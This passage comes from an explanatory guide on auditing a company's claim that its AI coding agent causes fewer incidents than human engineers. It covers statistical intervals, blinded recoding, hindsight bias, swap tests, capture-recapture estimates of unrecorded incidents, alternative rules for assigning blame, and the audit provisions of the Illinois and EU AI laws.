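| Agent | 32,000 | 12 | 0.38 |
| Joint | 8,000 | 10 | 1.25 |

In these records, the agent working alone has about the same incident rate as people, while joint work has about three times that rate. The rate for joint work may be higher because engineers asked for the agent's help with the hardest changes, or because their logins gave it permissions it didn't normally have. The company could test the second explanation by giving the agent its own restricted account for the same kind of work.

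## How to audit a human baseline

Companies usually present a safety claim as a single number, such as "40 per cent fewer incidents than our engineers". An auditor can't repeat the six months of work behind it, but with access to the records, they can check whether reviewers treated people and the agent alike, whether the company missed more events for one than for the other, and how much the result depends on the rule for assigning incidents.

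### Checking for chance first

The quickest check needs only the two incident counts. In the earlier invented example, the investigator's corrected figures were 22 agent incidents in 40,000 changes and 40 human incidents in 100,000, a ratio of 1.38. If incidents happen independently, an approximate 95 per cent interval for the ratio is:

s = √(1/22 + 1/40) = 0.265

e^(1.96 × s) = 1.68

lower limit = 1.375 ÷ 1.68 = 0.82

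upper limit = 1.375 × 1.68 = 2.31

The agent could plausibly have anywhere from 18 per cent fewer incidents than people to more than twice as many, so the data do not show which is safer. At the same incident rates, the company would need about 16 months of records, instead of six, for the interval to exclude equal safety.

The same calculation, applied to the 12 agent incidents and 50 human ones in the company's original announcement, gives a ratio of 0.60 with an interval from 0.32 to 1.13. Because the interval includes 1, even the company's own figures did not show that its agent was safer.

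The interval is too narrow if incidents come in clusters, for example if one faulty setting caused five of the agent's 22 incidents. It also accounts only for chance. If reviewers judged one side more harshly, more data would narrow the interval around the wrong ratio.

### Blind recoding

In blind recoding, at least two new coders who know the work judge whether each action in a sample of files was a mistake, without knowing how the event ended or whether a person or an agent acted. The auditor first removes names, account details and the ending from each file. The auditor also adds files about changes that caused no trouble, because coders who receive only incident files know that every one ended badly.

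An auditor should worry if blinding changes the result more for one side than the other. Suppose the company's reviewers blamed the engineer in 36 of the 40 human incidents but the agent in only 11 of its 22. Blind coders find a mistake by the engineer in 24 and by the agent in 13, or about 60 per cent of each. The reviewers were harsh on people and lenient on the agent, which gives a distortion factor of 0.56 (50 per cent ÷ 90 per cent). If they had been equally harsh on both, the ratio of agent to human error rates would not have changed.

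Breast cancer screening provides some of the best evidence that blinding matters. An interval cancer appears after a normal screening result and before the next screening. Reviewers look back at the earlier mammogram and decide whether the radiologist missed the cancer. In *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005), six radiologists reviewed 231 such cancers from Norway in four ways. In the blinded reviews, the films were mixed with films from healthy women and from women whose cancers were found at screening.

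| Type of review | Cancers judged missed |
|---|---|
| Blinded, individual | 19.9% |
| Blinded, in pairs | 23.4% |
| Informed, individual | 35.9% |
| Informed, by consensus | 33.8% |

If the human error rate came from informed individual review and the AI system's from blind review, the radiologists' rate would be 1.8 times as high as it would be under blind review. Some of the extra misses may be real, since a reviewer who knows where the tumour appeared can find a faint sign that others overlooked. But a sign that radiologists notice only when they know where to look is weak grounds for calling the first reading an error.

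Radiologists in a blinded review still know that they are taking part in a review. In *A True Screening Environment for Review of Interval Breast Cancers*, Gordon, Borugian and Warren-Burhenne (2006) avoided this by mixing 21 old films into radiologists' daily work, no more than one at a time. The radiologists classified three as missed, compared with six in the usual review. A difference of three cancers is weak evidence by itself, but it is in the same direction as the Norwegian result.

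Blinding can also expose a doubtful expert opinion. HealthDay's *Blinded Radiologists, Expert Witnesses Differ in Conclusions* describes a test of three findings that expert witnesses had reported in a lawsuit. Of 31 radiologists who knew nothing about the case, 19 saw one of the findings and none saw the other two. In a comparison case with no lawsuit, 30 of the 31 identified everything, so they could evidently read such scans.

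The MPL Association's *Bias in Radiology Litigation* considers blinding impractical for most medical records but well suited to images. In *Adherence to guidelines and suboptimal practice in term breech delivery*, Bjellmo, Hjelle and colleagues (2019) had two obstetricians review case summaries of Norwegian births without knowing which babies had died. However, a colleague who knew the outcomes had written the summaries, and the final judgements came from a meeting that included two unblinded reviewers. That meeting found suboptimal care in 37 per cent of the hospital births in which the baby died and 7 per cent of those in which it survived. Care may have been worse in the fatal cases, but the wording of the summaries or the discussion could also have contributed to the difference.

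Bjellmo and colleagues also asked the blinded obstetricians to predict whether each baby had survived. An auditor can test the blinding in a similar way, by asking coders to guess whether a human or an agent acted in each file. Coders may recognize an agent by its speed, since it may issue 40 commands in a minute, which no engineer could do. If coders guess correctly on 30 of 40 files, 20 from humans and 20 from agents, the blinding has probably failed.

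Some questions can't be answered without knowing the outcome, such as whether a particular change caused an outage. For these, the auditor can work in two stages, as five radiologists did in *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*. They first scored 110 earlier examinations blind. In 53, none of the five saw anything suspicious, so they recorded that no cancer had been visible and did not reopen those cases. They then discussed the other 57 with full information.

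### Why a warning is not enough

Telling coders to ignore the outcome often fails, though it would take less work. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) played 76 students a half-hour recording about a city with a new drawbridge. An operator would cost $100,000 each winter and could prevent a flood costing $1 million, so hiring one made sense only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 per cent. Some students decided in advance whether to hire the operator. Others heard that the city had not hired one and that a flood had followed, and they decided whether the city was liable.

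Only 24 per cent of the first group would have hired the operator, but 57.7 per cent of the second group held the city liable. The judge warned a third group of students about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out. In that group, 56.0 per cent held the city liable, so the warning made almost no difference.

Kneer and Skoczen, in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, had more success with other methods. In their main story, a farmer spends her flood-protection money on her workers' kitchens. Participants read either that no flood came or that a flood killed three people. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more harshly participants judged her when the story included the flood.

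| Method | Negligence: without, with | Blame: without, with |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the risk before learning the outcome | 0.61, 0.46 | 0.70, 0.56 |
| Read both possible endings, then learn which happened | 0.60, 0.12 | 0.94, 0.48 |
| Read an expert's statement that the risk was 5% | 0.61, 0.28 | 0.70, 0.38 |

The second and third methods made the difference in negligence too small to distinguish from chance, but people still blamed the farmer more after a flood. In a second story, about a speeding driver, estimating the risk first did not reduce blame. Relying on an expert's statement is also risky in an audit, because a company could choose an expert who gives a convenient number. Kneer and Skoczen urge extreme care with expert testimony of this kind.

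These results suggest hiding the outcome from coders where possible and otherwise giving them a realistic alternative ending to consider. Hindsight bias is moderate but persistent. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations across 95 studies. More recently, *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* found that training people to judge their own performance did not significantly reduce hindsight bias in their memory of how confident they had been.

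### The swap test

A swap test shows whether coders treat people and agents differently. The auditor writes two versions of each account, identical except that one names an engineer and the other an AI agent, and gives each coder one version at random. The company's own reviewers should take this test, since the claim is based on how they usually assign blame.

If reviewers blame the "engineer" in 75 per cent of accounts and the "agent" in 55 per cent of otherwise identical accounts, the label alone creates a distortion factor of 0.73 (55 divided by 75). The auditor needs a few hundred judgements to be confident of this, because with only 20 per label, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

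Changing one detail of a case can reveal a bias that reviewers would not notice in themselves. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee doctors assessed six cases whose versions differed only in the final sentence, which gave the patient's outcome. They scored the trainees' reasoning 6.26 out of 10 on average when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. Scores of 5 or below meant insufficient performance, so the final sentence could decide whether a trainee passed.

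Studies that swap a human for a machine have produced less consistent results. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) notes that Awad and colleagues found people blamed the automated driver less when both drivers erred, while Franklin and colleagues found people blamed automated drivers more in all the situations they tested. An experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reversed the roles of a person and an AI in a story about hacking bank accounts. Participants tended to see whichever one carried out the hacking as more of a cause, and the results fitted earlier evidence that people blame a system less than a human for the same decision. An auditor therefore can't take a correction from this research and has to test the reviewers who coded the incidents.

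The causes listed on the review form may also affect where reviewers place blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* compares how mock jurors divide fault when they can and cannot assign some of it to the AI. An auditor could likewise remove "agent" from the list on half the forms and see whether reviewers blame the engineer or "equipment" instead.

A swap test can miss bias that is already in the account. If the original investigator wrote that engineers "accidentally deleted" something and that the agent "chose to delete" it, changing the label doesn't change the verb. Some differences in coding are also reasonable, since a coder who reads that an agent acted may have good reason to ask who set its permissions.

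### The recording check

Recoding cannot find an incident that nobody recorded. For that, the auditor needs an independent source, such as system logs, customer complaints or insurance claims, and compares it with the company's files. If the two lists are independent, their overlap gives an estimate of the total, a method known as capture-recapture:

estimated total = (events on first list × events on second list) ÷ events on both

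Suppose customers complained about 30 outages that engineers caused, and the company's files include 18 of these among the 40 they attribute to engineers. The estimated total of engineer-caused outages is 40 × 30 ÷ 18, or 66.7, so the company recorded an estimated 60 per cent of them. Customers also complained about 20 outages that the agent caused, and the company had recorded 19 of these, or 95 per cent. This difference would worry an auditor because correcting for it lowers the ratio from 1.38 to 0.87.

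The correction is uncertain because it rests on only 30 complaints. The true share of human incidents recorded could be between about 42 and 75 per cent. The agent looks worse than people if that share is above 69 per cent, so this check could not show whether the agent does worse.

The share of road injuries that police record can vary widely. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) cites a Scottish study in which police had no record of 45 per cent of road casualties admitted to hospital. In Hong Kong, police recorded nearly 60 per cent of crashes that required hospital care, but only about a third of those involving children and cyclists.

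The Hong Kong figures also show why capture-recapture can fail. The method assumes that every event is equally likely to appear on a list and that appearing on one list does not affect the chance of appearing on the other. If engineers file a report only after a customer complains, the lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. The estimate is also too low if both lists mostly miss short outages.

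An auditor who has no second list can model which events go missing. *Method for recovering data on unreported low-severity crashes* (Morando, 2025) assumes a particular distribution of crash severity and a reporting rate that changes with severity. On those assumptions, it estimates that about 77 per cent of rear-end crashes with only property damage go unreported. Correcting for this would multiply the recorded count by 4.3. NHTSA's figure of 60 per cent, which covers damage-only crashes of all kinds, would multiply it by 2.5. If either figure could apply, the auditor should show the result under both.

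Auditors can also search a random sample of changes with no recorded incident, but this works badly for rare events. If engineers had 27 unrecorded incidents in 100,000 changes, a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. Auditors would do better to search changes that were soon reversed or were followed by a drop in traffic.

An auditor can also test the check itself by relabelling some known agent incidents as human in a copy of the company's files, then counting how many the check finds. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) uses a similar test. It relabels 25, 50 or 75 per cent of known animal collisions as ordinary crashes, then compares the estimated shortfall in recorded animal collisions with the true one.

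### The rule-change test

In the rule-change test, the auditor recalculates the ratio under every defensible rule for assigning blame and publishes the full range of results. The table does this for the invented company, whose agent made 8,000 changes under engineers' logins, with 10 incidents. Engineers approved all 8,000 changes. In the last row, four incidents move from the human count to the agent's because the logs don't show who acted.

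| Rule | Agent incidents | Human incidents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose login it was | 12 in 40,000 | 50 in 100,000 | 0.60 |
| Who approved the change | 12 in 32,000 | 50 in 108,000 | 0.81 |
| Joint work left out | 12 in 32,000 | 40 in 100,000 | 0.94 |
| Who acted | 22 in 40,000 | 40 in 100,000 | 1.38 |
| Who acted, unclear cases charged to agent | 26 in 40,000 | 36 in 100,000 | 1.81 |

The login rule is indefensible because it assigns incidents by account but counts changes the agent made under engineers' logins in the agent's total. The other four rules are reasonable ways to compare the agent with engineers, and they give ratios from 0.81 to 1.81. An auditor should worry when the range includes 1, as it does here, or when the company published only the rule that suited it best. Each ratio also needs its own interval to show the uncertainty due to chance.

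The Norwegian mammogram study shows how wide such a range can be. It compared blinded with informed review, and varied how suspicious an image had to look and how many radiologists had to agree before a cancer counted as missed. When at least four radiologists had to find the image probably malignant, only 1.3 per cent of the cancers counted as missed. The highest figure, from informed individual review, was 35.9 per cent, nearly 28 times as high. By contrast, Waymo's injury rate stayed well below the human rate under quite different counting methods.

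The test cannot show which rule is right, and the range of ratios it produces depends on who lists the rules. A company could leave out an unfavourable rule, and a critic could add an absurd one to make any result look uncertain. The auditor should therefore write down the rules, with a reason for each, before calculating any ratios.

### Rare and severe harms

A company should report severe harms separately, because in a total, a permanent loss of customer data counts the same as a five-minute outage.

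Severe harms are also too rare for an ordinary comparison. Suppose engineers permanently lost customer data once in 100,000 changes and the agent never did in 40,000. When no events have occurred, a rough 95 per cent upper limit for the rate is 3 divided by the number of changes:

3 ÷ 40,000 = 7.5 per 100,000 changes

The agent's perfect record is therefore compatible with a rate 7.5 times the one observed for engineers, which is based on a single event. To bring the limit down to 1 per 100,000, the agent would need to make 300,000 changes without losing any data. That would take nearly four years at its current pace, and a new version released in that time could behave differently.

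An auditor can look for other evidence, such as deletions that somebody stopped in time, or tests in which the agent has the chance to delete important data in a copy of the live system. Neither measures how often severe harm happens in real work. If the possible damage is very large, whether the agent has permission to cause it matters more than whether its record is clean.

### Who should audit, and with what access

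The auditor should have no stake in the result and should choose the sample and the coders. The coders need to understand the job the humans were doing, because a specialist in AI safety may be unable to tell whether an engineer's emergency repair was sensible.

To run all four tests, the auditor needs the complete log of changes on both sides, including permissions, approvals and agent versions. The auditor also needs the incident files, including rejected cases, earlier drafts of the reports and the company's instructions to reviewers. Drafts matter because people sometimes edit the stated cause. For example, someone reportedly deleted a reference to AI from an Amazon briefing document. The company can hide staff names and have the auditor work on its premises, but it should not be able to block publication of the counts.

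Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits of AI developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both states require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, which Latham & Watkins calls a "self-described policy commitment".

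The Act prohibits financial interests between the developer and the auditor, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. These are good rules, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, although the developer may restrict copying and note-taking.

The larger problem is that the audit does not have to check a claim that an agent is safer than people. It checks whether a developer has followed the Act's requirements on managing catastrophic risk and publishing information about it.

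| What an auditor of a human baseline needs | What the Illinois Act supplies |
|---|---|
| All incidents, large and small | Reports of "critical safety incidents" only |
| Number of changes or hours of use | Not required |
| Who acted, and by what rule | Not required |
| Comparable records for people | Not required |
| Published results | A summary and a redacted report |

Critical safety incidents are mostly events involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, so the Kiro outage would probably not have qualified. Developers must report each incident within 72 hours, giving the date, the reason it qualifies and a short description. The public cannot obtain these reports through freedom of information requests, though the state will publish anonymised totals from 2029. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit report.

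The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The ban probably wouldn't cover a false claim that a coding agent causes fewer outages than engineers do, although laws on misleading advertising might.

In Europe, providers of high-risk AI systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025). But A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says the full rules for these systems will no longer start on 2 August 2026 as planned. Like robotaxi crash reports, the incident reports cannot support a comparison with humans without data on how much the systems were used and matching human records. For now, business customers are better placed than regulators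 to get those records, because they can demand access before they buy an agent.
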